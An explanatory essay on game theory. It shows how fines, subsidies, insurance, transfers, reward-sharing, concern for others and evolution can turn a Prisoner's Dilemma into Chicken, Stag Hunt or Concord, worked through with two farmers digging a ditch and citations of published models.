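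Ana might try to compensate Ben for agreeing to cooperate. With the usual payoffs and her subsidy, she gets 1.5 by digging alone and Ben gets 5. Moving to mutual cooperation, at 3 each, would lose him 2 points and gain her only 1.5, so she couldn't compensate him even by giving up her whole gain. If R were 4, Ben would lose 1 and Ana would gain 2.5, so she could compensate him and still come out ahead. In general, the exploited player can do this only if 2R is greater than T + S.

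Bruns also warns that someone might act in bad faith to create an in-between game that suits them. Suppose each farmer has an old well that would save the harvest if the ditch silted up, and they agree to fill in both wells to show they are serious about digging. Ana fills hers in first, which makes mutual defection her worst outcome. Ben then keeps his well and stays at home. The agreement would have led to Chicken even if Ben had kept his word, but by breaking it he makes sure Ana is the one who digs.

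The same table shows what happens if Concord breaks down for one player only. If only Ben loses his compensation for digging alone, the game becomes Anticipation, and both farmers can keep digging. If the village instead stops fining Ben for staying at home while Ana digs, the game becomes Hegemony, where she keeps digging and he stops, so a lapse in enforcement for one player harms the other, who still has every reason to cooperate.

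### When a selfish player chooses the next game

Bruns treats the favoured player as an obstacle. In *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes*, Seth Frey and Curtis Atkisson give that player complete control and ask where the changes lead. Two players start with a game picked at random from the 144 and play its equilibrium. Whoever earns more chooses the next game from the current game's six neighbours, and makes every later choice too. If they earn the same in the first game, one of them is picked at random to take control.

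The chooser wants a game with only one equilibrium, in which both players use definite strategies and the chooser gets the best outcome. The chooser ignores the other player's payoff. The process ends when no neighbouring game is better by these standards.

An exhaustive search found 54 possible end points for a given chooser. Half of them, 27, are win-win games, compared with a quarter of all the games on the map. The nine win-win games that aren't end points have a second equilibrium, as the Stag Hunt does. Of the 27 end points that aren't win-win, 18 give the other player the second-best outcome and nine give the second-worst.

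The probability doubles because the outcome must be an equilibrium. The chooser's favourite outcome can be stable only if the other player wouldn't gain by switching strategy, so the other player must prefer it to the outcome that switching would produce. An outcome picked at random from the four has a one in four chance of being a player's best, but one already known to beat a particular alternative has a one in two chance.

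Half of the end points are win-win, but that does not mean half of the journeys reach one, especially those that begin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The chooser may alter either player's payoffs, and a low swap in the other player's ranking leads to Called Bluff, where the partner digs alone. Called Bluff is the dilemma's only neighbour that meets all the chooser's demands, so a selfish player in control would take that one step and stop. The nearest win-win end point is three swaps away. Frey and Atkisson suggest that kinder players would be at least as likely to reach good outcomes, but for players in this dilemma, the share of win-win end points gives little reason to leave the choice to a selfish player.

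The effect also fades as the number of players grows. Three players with two choices each face eight outcomes, and the chance that all three rank the same one best is 1 in 64. With six players it is less than one in a billion. Requiring the chooser's favourite to be stable still helps, but it only means that each other player prefers that outcome to the one they could reach by switching alone. In a three-player game where the chooser's favourite is an equilibrium, it is also the best outcome for both other players in only 1 case in 16. Frey and Atkisson found that as players were added, the payoffs in the end points soon became about as unequal as those in other games. Win-win games also become rarer when each player has more choices. The result therefore applies to two players with few choices, where nobody can outvote the chooser.

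### When payoffs evolve without a designer

Payoffs can also change through natural selection, without anyone choosing the game. Biologists have modelled this in several ways, and the dilemma ends in some models but not in others. The models differ mainly in what else changes when a payoff improves.

Worden and Levin (2007) report the most hopeful result in *Evolutionary escape from the prisoner's dilemma*. In their model, players occasionally gain new options, and selection keeps the ones that do well. The game gradually and reliably turns into byproduct mutualism, in which each player helps the other by doing what is best for itself and is no longer tempted to defect. They conclude that lasting Prisoner's Dilemmas may be less common than people expect.

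In *How selection acts on interactions, and why it favors mutual benefit*, Worden (2008) reports the same outcome when mutations directly alter the entries of the payoff table. He finds mathematically that the direct effect of selection always favors mutual benefit. Mutual benefit may still fail to appear, because the other population's evolution also alters the interaction or because the necessary variation never arises. Escaping the dilemma therefore depends on a supply of better options that don't create new temptations.

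#### Rising rewards and rising temptation

In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) remove that freedom. Their players meet repeatedly in a *donation game*, where a cooperator loses C and the partner gains B. In each round T is therefore B, R is B − C, P is 0 and S is −C, so greed and fear both equal C. Each player's strategy depends only on what happened in the previous round. Strategies and payoffs both mutate, and players tend to copy those who earn more.

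The crucial assumption is that a larger benefit comes with a larger cost. In the main simulations B = 1.25C + 1.75, starting from a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Cooperators do well at first, and mutations that raise B − C spread among them. But if the cost reaches 9, for example, the benefit is 13. The reward for mutual cooperation has then doubled from 2 to 4, while the temptation to defect has risen from 3 to 13. Defectors take over, and in many runs the population's average payoff falls, even though mutual cooperation would yield more than it did at the start.

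The analysis shows that as the ratio of B to C falls, fewer cooperative strategies can resist invasion and more defecting ones can. A cooperative strategy is robust if selection favours no mutant strategy against it. One example is a player who cooperates after mutual cooperation but always defects after being the only one to cooperate. At a ratio of 3 to 1, this strategy can be robust with any probability of cooperating after mutual defection. At 13 to 9, that probability must be below 4/9.

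The outcome depends on how the cost changes with the benefit. Cooperation survives if the benefit grows while the cost stays fixed. If the cost rises faster than the benefit, selection favours smaller benefits and costs, which shrink until the cost reaches zero and the dilemma disappears. Stewart and Plotkin think their trade-off is realistic for some marine bacteria, which release molecules that gather iron for the whole group. Mutations that make a cell better at taking up the iron increase both its benefit and its metabolic cost.

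In a further version, a lone cooperator can recover a share α of the benefit B, so S becomes αB − C. Cooperation collapses as before, but the few remaining cooperators then gain from any mutation that raises α. Once α exceeds C/B, S is above P and the game is Chicken. α keeps rising to its maximum of 1, and strategies that take turns cooperating come to dominate. When α is 1, two players who alternate average B − C/2 each, more than the B − C they would get by cooperating every time. The low swap has moved the population out of mutual defection but has not restored steady cooperation.

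The collapse also depends on how evolution works in the model. Stewart and Plotkin assume that mutations are rare, so one strategy usually takes over a population of 100 before the next appears. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) uses larger populations and higher mutation rates, and finds nearly full cooperation in donation games even when the cost exceeds 99% of the benefit. In Stewart and Plotkin's main case, the cost never reaches 80% of the benefit. This isn't a direct test, because Nowak keeps the payoffs fixed and says that convergence could take very long when the cost is high. But it suggests that a falling benefit-to-cost ratio need not bring cooperation down everywhere.

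#### From dilemma to harmony by way of Chicken

In *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (2026), Király, Varga and Garay link the payoffs to an animal's body size. Two predators happen to hunt the same herd, and each can stalk or openly chase. Chasing counts as cooperation because it takes more effort but makes the partner's hunt more likely to succeed. A predator of size m can catch prey of mass m³ but eat only an amount m, and a partner that has caught nothing can eat what is left. As body size slowly evolves, behaviour adapts quickly to each new size.

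Predators between about 0.58 and 1 in size are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They catch less than they could eat, so they leave nothing behind, and each does better by stalking. Selection favours larger bodies because they bring in more food. Above size 1, a successful hunter leaves some meat. A lone chaser can now feed on a stalking partner's kill, which makes up for what it loses by chasing instead of stalking. This raises S above P and turns the game into Chicken. The probability of chasing rises smoothly with size, from zero at size 1 to about 61% at size 1.2. At size √2, or about 1.41, one kill feeds both animals fully, and they always chase.

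This route starts with the low swap but doesn't leave one player permanently exploited. All the predators are the same size except while a new mutation spreads, so their rankings change almost together and the one-sided games don't last. Király and colleagues say the key to cooperation is the assumption that prey size grows faster than appetite. The faster growth creates a surplus that goes to the partner, whereas in Stewart and Plotkin's model a larger benefit comes with a greater cost of cooperating.

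Growth also has to be favoured. Below a size of about 0.58, the predators are in Deadlock, which Király and colleagues count as a harmony game because individual and joint interests agree. These predators do better by becoming smaller, so they never reach the dilemma or the route out of it.

The final step to harmony depends on the exact numbers in the model. With those that Király and colleagues chose, T and R are equal at every size above √2, so the game is on the border between Chicken and Concord. A stalker whose partner chases succeeds with probability 0.425. If that probability were 0.4, greed would be negative and large predators would be in Concord. At 0.45, they would remain in Chicken and would still stalk about 7% of the time. Király and colleagues call it a toy model, meant to show that such a path is possible, and note that large predators don't always end up in a harmony game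 of chasers.

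## How large must the change be, and which payoffs should it touch?

In the predator model, a small difference in one probability determined whether large predators ended up in Chicken or Concord. Similarly, if a village uses a fine to get two farmers to dig out their ditch, the same fine can lead to different games depending on the farmers' original payoffs. Some types of fine can't lead to Concord, however large they are.

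### Greed and fear set the thresholds

Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Removing greed alone leads to the Stag Hunt, removing fear alone leads to Chicken, and removing both makes cooperation dominant.

How large the change must be depends on the sizes of greed and fear. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, greed is 2 and fear is 1, which makes the dilemma greed-heavy. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, greed is 1 and fear is 2, which makes it fear-heavy. Suppose the village fines every farmer who stays at home, whatever the neighbour does. T and P both fall by the amount of the fine, so greed and fear do too.

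| Original payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Fine | Payoffs after the fine (T, R, P, S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 3.5, 3, −0.5, 0 | Chicken |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, 3, −1.5, 0 | Concord |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1.5 | 2.5, 3, 0.5, 0 | Stag Hunt |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5, 3, −0.5, 0 | Concord |

A fine of 1.5 removes the smaller incentive to defect, which is fear in the greed-heavy dilemma and greed in the fear-heavy one, but leaves part of the larger incentive. Cooperation becomes dominant only when the fine exceeds the larger incentive, which is 2 in both dilemmas.

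A fine that is too small can leave the farmers worse off. With a fine of 0.5, both games are still Prisoner's Dilemmas, and the farmers stay at home and pay. Even a fine of 1.5 may do harm in the fear-heavy dilemma. If the farmers don't trust each other enough to start digging, each gets 0.5 instead of 2.

This assumes that players respond only when a payoff crosses a threshold, but real people may respond sooner. In *Cooperation in PD Games*, Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001) ran four one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and found that normalised measures of greed and fear were important predictors of participants' choices.

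### What each instrument changes

Helbing and Lozano give a general rule for taxes that depend on what both players did. A tax on mutual cooperation increases greed, and a tax on defecting alone reduces it. A tax on cooperating alone increases fear, and a tax on mutual defection reduces it. Rewards count as negative taxes. Each payoff affects only one of greed or fear, so a measure that changes only T or R does not change fear.

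The table applies this rule to the usual payoffs. Its last column shows how large each measure must be to change the game.

| Measure | Payoffs changed | Greed | Fear | Result with 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on every defection | T and P fall | Falls | Falls | Chicken above 1, Concord above 2 |
| Subsidy for every act of cooperation | R and S rise | Falls | Falls | Chicken above 1, Concord above 2 |
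| Fine on lone defection only | T falls | Falls | Same | Stag Hunt above 2 |
| Reward for mutual cooperation | R rises | Falls | Same | Stag Hunt above 2 |
| Insurance for a lone cooperator | S rises | Same | Falls | Chicken above 1 |
| Transfer from lone defector to lone cooperator | T falls, S rises | Falls | Falls | Chicken above 1, Concord above 2 |

**Fine on lone defection.** A village might fine only those who stay at home while a neighbour digs, perhaps because it acts only on complaints and nobody complains if nobody digs. If Ben stays at home, Ana still gets 1 for staying at home and 0 for digging, however large the fine. The fine can therefore never lead to Concord. A reward for mutual cooperation has the same weakness, because a farmer who digs alone doesn't receive it.

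**Insurance.** If the village pays 1.5 to any farmer who digs alone, each farmer will dig when the other stays at home, but still gains 2 by staying at home when the other digs. The game becomes Chicken. In both of its stable outcomes, one farmer digs and the village pays 1.5 every year. More generous insurance doesn't help. A payment above 3 makes digging alone better than digging together, which turns the game into Battle.

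If the village adds a fine of 3 for lone defection, as in the first example of Concord, both farmers dig, so the village neither pays the insurance nor collects the fine. The insurance therefore costs the village something only if the farmers still have a reason to exploit each other.

**Transfer.** The village could instead make a farmer who stays at home pay a neighbour who digs. A payment of 2.2 would lower T to 2.8 and raise S to 2.2, enough to turn the game into Concord. The transfer needs no outside money, and the farmers pay nothing when they make the same choice. If the payment is above 2.5, S exceeds T and the game becomes Harmony. If it is above 3, a farmer gets more from digging alone than from digging together, though digging is still dominant.

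### Fines and subsidies cost different amounts

A subsidy of 2.5 for digging has the same effect on the farmers' choices as a fine of 2.5 for staying at home. With the usual payoffs, the subsidy gives T = 5, R = 5.5, P = 1 and S = 2.5. Each payoff is 2.5 higher than under the fine, so the differences between payoffs are the same. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, shows that this also holds in larger groups. A rational person's decision to join in depends on the sum of the reward for joining and the punishment for staying out, not on how it is split.

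Subsidies and fines differ in cost. If both farmers dig, the village pays 5 a year in subsidies but collects no fines. In a group of n people of whom k cooperate, rewarding each cooperator with M costs Mk in total, while punishments of the same size for everyone else add up to M(n − k). If 90 farmers out of 100 dig, the village must either pay 90 rewards or impose 10 fines. Oliver concludes that, if a reward and a punishment cost the same per person, rewards are cheaper when fewer than half cooperate and punishments when more than half do. She expects rewards to suit tasks that a few people can do for everyone, such as lobbying, and punishments to suit tasks that need nearly everyone, such as strikes.

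Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010), in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*, point out that someone who threatens a punishment can use it to back another threat if the other person complies, whereas someone who promises a reward needs a new one each time. A village that can afford only one court case could therefore threaten its farmers one after another, as long as each complies.

#### When inspectors make mistakes

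A successful fine costs nothing to impose only if the village can tell who dug. In *Carrots vs. Sticks*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017) calculate how imperfect monitoring weakens incentives. A fine's effect on behaviour equals its size multiplied by the probability of an inspection and by one minus the sum of two error rates. The two errors are mistaking a farmer who dug for one who stayed at home, and the reverse.

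Suppose inspectors check each farm with probability 0.5, and each error rate is 10%. A fine then has only 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 of its nominal effect, so the village needs a fine of 6.25 to match a certain fine of 2.5. A farmer who always digs will pay an average of about 0.31 a year in wrongful fines. A reward must also rise to 6.25, and will cost the village an average of about 2.81 a year for each farmer who digs. If the village keeps the incentive constant as errors become more frequent, the average wrongful fine and the average reward rise by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 2.5.

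Rewards can also be better when the authority doesn't know who is able to comply. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give the example of a rule requiring people to compose good music, which most couldn't do with reasonable effort. Enforcing it with punishments would mean punishing many people and changing little.

#### Who will provide the incentive?

Oliver notes that rewarding or punishing people is itself a contribution to the common good, so group members may leave that work to others. But its costs differ from those of the original task, so someone may be willing to provide an incentive even though cooperating without one would be irrational. Mutual cooperation would raise Ana's payoff from 1 to 3. She would therefore gain from hiring a warden for less than 2 even if Ben paid nothing, though she would prefer that he pay.

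Punishment can also change the payoffs in unintended ways. Oliver warns that a person who resents a punishment may come to dislike helping the people who imposed it. That dislike lowers R and S for that person, which raises both greed and fear, so a fine that was once large enough may no longer be.

### What does a promise cost when it works?

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers an outsider who wants to change a game's outcome but can't change the rules, forbid a choice or make the players pay. The outsider can only promise payments for particular outcomes, and the players believe the promises. The analysis assumes only that players avoid *dominated strategies*, those that are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better, so they needn't predict each other's choices.

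An outcome has a *k-implementation* if an outsider can promise payments that make rational players choose it and end up paying no more than k. The lowest possible k is the sum of the most that each player could gain by departing alone from the desired outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could gain T − R by leaving mutual cooperation, so the lowest k is 2(T − R), which is 4 in the greed-heavy dilemma and 2 in the fear-heavy one.

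In the fear-heavy dilemma, the outsider could promise each farmer 1 if both dig, and 2.5 to a farmer who digs alone. If the neighbour digs, a farmer then gets 4 by digging and 4 by staying at home. If the neighbour stays at home, the farmer gets 2.5 by digging and 2 by staying at home. Digging is never worse and sometimes better, so both farmers dig. The outsider pays each of them 1 and never pays the 2.5.

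A flat subsidy for digging would have to be at least 2 for each farmer, or 4 in total. It costs more than the separate promises because it pays each farmer enough to remove fear even when both dig and have nothing to fear. In the greed-heavy dilemma, greed is larger than fear, so a flat subsidy and the separate promises both cost 4.

Monderer and Tennenholtz also prove that an outcome costs nothing to implement exactly when it is already an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, an outsider can therefore secure mutual cooperation at no cost by promising to cover a lone cooperator's loss. Chicken is as far from Concord on the map of games as the Stag Hunt is, but mutual cooperation there still costs 2(T − R), as much as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same T and R. This counts against Bruns's suggestion that Chicken may be easier to solve than the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least when the outsider can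 only promise payments.

An outsider can bring about either of the unequal outcomes in Chicken without paying anything, because both are equilibria. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example with two agents who must each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 from having the fast provider alone and 4 from having the slow one alone. If they choose the same provider, each gets 3 from the fast one or 2 from the slow one. An outsider promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now the first agent's dominant choice and the slow provider is the second agent's, so they choose different providers and the outsider pays nothing.

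The players must believe the promises, and the outsider must be able to see what the players did. A player's mistake could trigger a payment that the outsider never expected to make. The analysis also leaves out private deals between the players. If the two agents could make a binding deal, they could both choose the fast provider, collect the 10 and share a total of 16 instead of 10.

### Sharing the payoffs

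Players can also change the game without an outsider by agreeing to share what they earn. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask how much of their own rewards players can keep while still making cooperation the dominant strategy. In the simplest version, two players sign a binding contract before the game. Each keeps a share s of their earnings and gives the rest to the other.

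If both players make the same choice, they earn the same amount and the payments cancel out. If only one defects, that player gives up (1 − s)T and receives (1 − s)S. The contract therefore moves (1 − s)(T − S) from the defector to the cooperator, like the village's transfer. To make cooperation dominant, this amount must cover both greed and fear. The share that each player gives away must therefore be at least

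(the larger of greed and fear) / (T − S).

At exactly this share, a player is indifferent in at least one case, so the share must be slightly larger for the player to strictly prefer cooperating. Ana and Ben would have to give away 40% of their earnings in the greed-heavy dilemma and 50% in the fear-heavy one. A fine would have to be the same size in both dilemmas.

Willis and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, in which each player must give away a quarter. In their examples of Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the share rises to a third, even though these games are closer to Concord and each has only greed or only fear to remove. The share is larger because the gap between T and S is 3 instead of 4, so sharing the same percentage moves less money.

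When one farmer digs alone in the fear-heavy dilemma, the pair earns 4 + 0 instead of 2 + 2, so the total doesn't increase. If they share everything equally and Ben stays at home, Ana gets 2 whether she digs or not. Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if each act of cooperation increases the total, so this one falls just outside their definition.

#### Would the players sign?

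In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain from the contract because they would otherwise defect. In Chicken, whether a player gains depends on what they expect the other to do without it. With the payoffs that Willis and colleagues use, a player who thinks the other will cooperate anyway expects 4 from defecting but only 3 from signing the contract, so they have a reason to refuse.

The contract also needs a currency that the players value equally and some way to enforce the payments. It doesn't have to specify what anyone must do, so it can be simpler than an agreement to cooperate. For example, two farmers could agree to pool part of their harvests without defining how much digging is enough.

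#### More than two players

Players must share more of their rewards in larger groups if everyone affects everyone else. Willis and colleagues extend their Prisoner's Dilemma so that each defector gains 1, while each cooperator provides benefits worth 3, divided equally among the others. For cooperation to be in each player's interest, players can keep at most 60% of their own rewards in a group of three, and only 25% in a group of ten.

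The limit depends on who benefits from whom. Suppose the players form a circle, and each cooperator gives the whole benefit of 3 to one neighbour. Each player then needs to share only with the person whose choice affects them, and can keep up to 75% however large the circle is. If the contract instead required equal sharing with everyone, the limits would be the same as when everyone affects everyone else.

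#### Caring about the other player

Concern for another person can have the same effect on choices as a sharing contract. *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (Zizzo, 2004) studies players who add a fraction of the other's payoff to their own. A player who adds a fraction w makes the same choices as one who keeps 1/(1 + w) of each reward and exchanges the rest for the same share of the other player's. Zizzo calls a positive change like this a harmony transformation because it brings the players' interests closer together.

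When S is 0, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once w, the weight each player puts on the other's payoff, reaches (T − R)/R. This threshold is two thirds in the greed-heavy dilemma and one third in the fear-heavy one. Fear disappears when w exceeds P/(T − P), which is one quarter in the greed-heavy dilemma. So as players in that dilemma care more about each other, the game becomes Chicken before cooperation becomes dominant.

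In the fear-heavy dilemma, the same formula gives a threshold of 1. Farmers who add between a third and all of each other's payoff to their own are in a Stag Hunt. They no longer gain by staying at home while the other digs, but they still have no reason to dig first. Even if they care about each other as much as about themselves, both staying at home is still an equilibrium, because digging alone wouldn't increase their total. Zizzo shows that this happens whenever S is 0 and P is at least half of T.

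Zizzo proves that, in any two-player game, a large enough w makes the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium. A player who leaves that outcome can't gain more than the other player loses, so enough concern for the loss outweighs the gain. The game may still have other equilibria.

He also measures the harmony of a game by the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1 for fully opposed interests to 1 for full agreement. In his examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which all have the same P, games with more harmony tend to need a smaller w to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But of the two dilemmas here, the fear-heavy one has less harmony, with a correlation of about −0.83 compared with about −0.69 for the greed-heavy one, and it needs only half as large a w. A single measure of harmony combines greed and fear, while the minimum w depends on the payoffs from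 defecting on a cooperator.

### Sudden and gradual transitions

Helbing and Lozano use the *replicator equation* to model how cooperation spreads in a large population whose members meet at random. If p is the share of cooperators, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p) [(S − P)(1 − p) − (T − R)p].

The part in square brackets is the average payoff from cooperating minus the average payoff from defecting. When it is positive, cooperation spreads. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if everyone makes the same choice, because they then have no other behaviour to copy. Helbing and Lozano assume that small random changes keep a few people trying the alternative.

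The earlier formula for Chicken gives the share of cooperators at which cooperating and defecting have equal payoffs, and a population playing Chicken settles at that share. In the Stag Hunt, the same formula gives a tipping point. Cooperation spreads above it and disappears below it.

The two dilemmas therefore respond differently to a rising fine on every defection. In the greed-heavy dilemma, cooperation begins when the fine passes 1, then spreads gradually until everyone cooperates at 2. A fine of 1.5 produces 50% cooperation. In the fear-heavy dilemma, a fine of 1.5 puts the tipping point at 50% cooperation. If almost everyone is defecting, defection persists until the fine nears 2, when cooperation suddenly takes over.

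The difference also matters if the village later reduces the fine. In the greed-heavy dilemma, a cut from 2.5 to 1.5 leads half the population to defect again. In the fear-heavy dilemma, the same cut leaves everyone cooperating, because the population starts well above the tipping point.

#### Six routes

Helbing and Lozano describe six routes out of the dilemma:

| Route | Sequence of games | What happens to cooperation |
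|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Concord | Suddenly takes over |
| 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Stag Hunt | Suddenly takes over if enough people cooperate at once |
| 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Chicken | Gradually spreads to part of the population |
| 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Chicken → Concord | Gradually spreads to everyone |
| 5 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Stag Hunt → Concord | Suddenly takes over, in Concord at the latest |
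| 6 | Prisoner's Dilemma → Chicken → Concord → Stag Hunt | Gradually spreads to everyone, then persists |

Route 1 occurs when greed and fear disappear together. In the donation game, both equal the cost of helping. If the players are relatives, so that a benefit to one counts partly as a benefit to the other, greed and fear fall equally and reach zero together. If greed starts larger, equal reductions lead through Chicken, as on route 4. If fear starts larger, they lead through the Stag Hunt, as on route 5. Helbing and Lozano print these two conditions the other way round, but their equations give the order stated here.

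Repeated play and punishment by cooperators can both lead to the Stag Hunt by route 2. Suppose cooperators in the greed-heavy dilemma each pay 1 to impose a fine of 3 on any defector they meet. The fine lowers T to 2 and removes greed, but the cost of punishing lowers S to −1 and increases fear from 1 to 2. The tipping point is now two thirds, whereas it would be one half if an outside authority imposed the same fine at no cost to the cooperators.

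On route 2, a population of defectors can remain stuck even though universal cooperation would be stable. Helbing and Lozano designed route 6 to avoid this by reaching the Stag Hunt only after everyone already cooperates. They suggest taxes that change over time. With the usual payoffs, the steps could be:

1. Insurance raises S from 0 to 1.5. The game becomes Chicken, and a fifth of the population cooperates.
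2. A fine of 3 on lone defection lowers T to 2. The game becomes Concord, and cooperation spreads to everyone.
3. The insurance ends, so S returns to 0. The game becomes a Stag Hunt with a tipping point of one half, but everyone is already cooperating and nobody gains by stopping.

Introducing the fine before the insurance would also work, and would avoid Chicken. But people might then not cooperate until the second measure, whereas on route 6 some cooperate after the first. Starting with Chicken is less of a problem here than it was for Ana and Ben. Members of a large population keep meeting new partners, so no one has to remain the victim of a partner who refuses to change the game.

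The last step, ending the insurance, brings fear back. If a shock then made more than half of the population defect, cooperation would collapse, whereas in Concord it would recover. Keeping the insurance would cost nothing in this model once everyone cooperates, because nobody then cooperates alone, though ending it might save on administration or prevent false claims.

#### Pressure that fades as cooperation spreads

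The measures so far have fixed sizes, but people may stop enforcing a rule once most others follow it. Helbing and Lozano model group pressure that reduces greed most when nobody cooperates and disappears when everyone does. Suppose that, in the greed-heavy dilemma, this pressure reduces greed by 8 when nobody cooperates, by 4 when half do and by nothing when all do. If more than about 18% cooperate at the start, the population settles at about 70% cooperation rather than 100%, because greed returns as the pressure fades. If the largest reduction is below about 5.8, cooperation dies out.

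Oliver describes a less stable version of this in law enforcement and the immunisation of schoolchildren. When nearly everyone complies, pursuing the few who don't may not be worthwhile, so the authorities stop. More people then break the rule, until enforcement becomes worthwhile again. In Helbing and Lozano's model, the pressure adjusts immediately and cooperation settles at a steady level, but authorities that notice changes late may keep alternating between strict enforcement and neglect.

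## Why can a Stag Hunt still leave everyone worse off?

In the fear-heavy dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a fine of 1.5 on lone defection lowers T from 4 to 2.5 and turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Ana and Ben may still both stay at home and get 2 each, as they did before the fine.

The farmers may even do worse than before. In the dilemma, neither had a reason to dig. Now a farmer who trusts the neighbour does, but the neighbour may not turn up. If they choose independently and each digs with a probability of one half, their average payoff is 1.875. With these payoffs, that shared probability must be above 60% for them to do better than before.

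### How much trust does cooperation need?

Mutual cooperation is *payoff-dominant*, which means it gives both players more than the other equilibrium, mutual defection. But defecting is the *maximin* choice, the one whose worst result is least bad. A farmer who digs may get 0, while a farmer who stays at home gets at least 2.

Both arguments leave out how likely the neighbour is to dig. If Ana thinks Ben will dig with probability p, she expects pR + (1 − p)S from digging and pT + (1 − p)P from staying at home. Digging is better on average when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S), which happens when p exceeds

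(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

This is the *trust threshold*. The numerator is fear, and the denominator is fear plus what a player gains by cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting. The threshold equals the tipping point for a large population.

A fine that lowers T to just below R makes R − T very small, so the threshold is close to 1. The table shows the effect of larger fines on lone defection in the fear-heavy dilemma.

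| Fine | T after the fine | Game | Trust threshold | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.9 | Stag Hunt | 95% | Stay at home |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | Stag Hunt | 80% | Stay at home |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | Assurance | 57% | Stay at home |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | Assurance | 44% | Stay at home |
| 4.5 | −0.5 | Coordination | 36% | Dig |

A fine of only 1.1 makes mutual cooperation stable, but each farmer must be almost certain that the other will dig before starting. Insuring farmers against digging alone also lowers the confidence they need. With a fine of 1.5, paying 1.5 to anyone who digs alone lowers it from 80% to 50%, the same as doubling the fine would.

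### Risk dominance

In their 1988 book on choosing between equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare how risky two equilibria are. For each equilibrium, they calculate what each player would lose if they alone departed from it, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is risk-dominant when R − T is greater than P − S, which happens exactly when the trust threshold is below one half.

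So a fine on lone defection creates a Stag Hunt if it exceeds greed, but it makes mutual cooperation risk-dominant only if it exceeds the sum of greed and fear. That sum is 3 in both the greed-heavy and the fear-heavy dilemma.

If the players have different payoffs, mutual cooperation is risk-dominant when their two thresholds add up to less than 1. For instance, Ana might need to be 80% confident that Ben will cooperate, while Ben needs to be only 10% confident that she will, which adds up to 0.9. Her caution matters less here because he has so little reason to hold back.

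*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) explains the rule by starting with an outside observer who doesn't know how confident each farmer is. The observer treats every level of confidence from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the threshold is 80%, only the top fifth of those levels would lead a farmer to dig, so the observer predicts that each farmer digs with probability 0.2. If the farmers start from this prediction, both stay at home, because 0.2 is far below the 0.8 they need.

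Van Damme and Carlsson also give an example in which the payoff-dominant choice is hard to recommend. You can accept a bet that pays you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar one, but costs you $90,000 if that person declines. You are both better off if you both accept than if you both decline. But accepting has a positive expected payoff only if the other person is more than 90% likely to accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first.

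### Distrust and dislike of risk

Two hunters may refuse to hunt stag for different reasons. One thinks his partner probably won't come. The other thinks his partner probably will, but can't bear the risk of going hungry.

Suppose hunting stag brings a hunter 9 units of meat if the other hunter joins in and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always brings 4. A hunter who cares only about the average amount of meat should hunt stag if the chance that the other will join in exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. Now suppose that the value of meat to a hunter is the square root of the amount, so that each extra unit matters less. The stag is then worth 3 and the hare 2, so the chance must exceed 2/3, or about 67%. If both hunters value meat this way, the risk-dominant choice changes from stag to hare, even though the amounts of meat are the same.

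Evidence that the partner is reliable helps a distrustful hunter. A risk-averse hunter may already have that evidence, and gains more from a smaller loss. If the camp gives one unit of meat to anyone who hunts stag alone, the risk-averse hunter's threshold for hunting stag falls from 67% to 50%. The ordinary formula gives the right threshold if the payoff table lists how much players value the outcomes, because those values already include their attitude to risk. If the table lists money or meat, the formula is right only for people who are indifferent to risk.

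In *Reference-Dependent Weak Dominance in 2×2 Coordination Games*, Lahiri (2026) describes a starker version, in which players compare each result with the payoff they can guarantee themselves. With the fine of 1.5, Ana can guarantee herself 2 by staying at home. Suppose she looks only at gains above 2. If Ben digs, she gains 1 by digging and 0.5 by staying at home, and if he doesn't, she gains nothing either way. Digging is never worse and sometimes better, so she digs. If she looks only at losses below 2, she may lose 2 by digging and loses nothing by staying at home, so she stays at home. In this model, her choice depends on whether she looks at gains or losses, and she doesn't need to estimate what Ben will do.

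### How small doubts spread

So far, the farmers have known the payoffs exactly. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs can eliminate one of the equilibria. In a *global game*, chance determines the payoffs, and each player sees them with a small private error.

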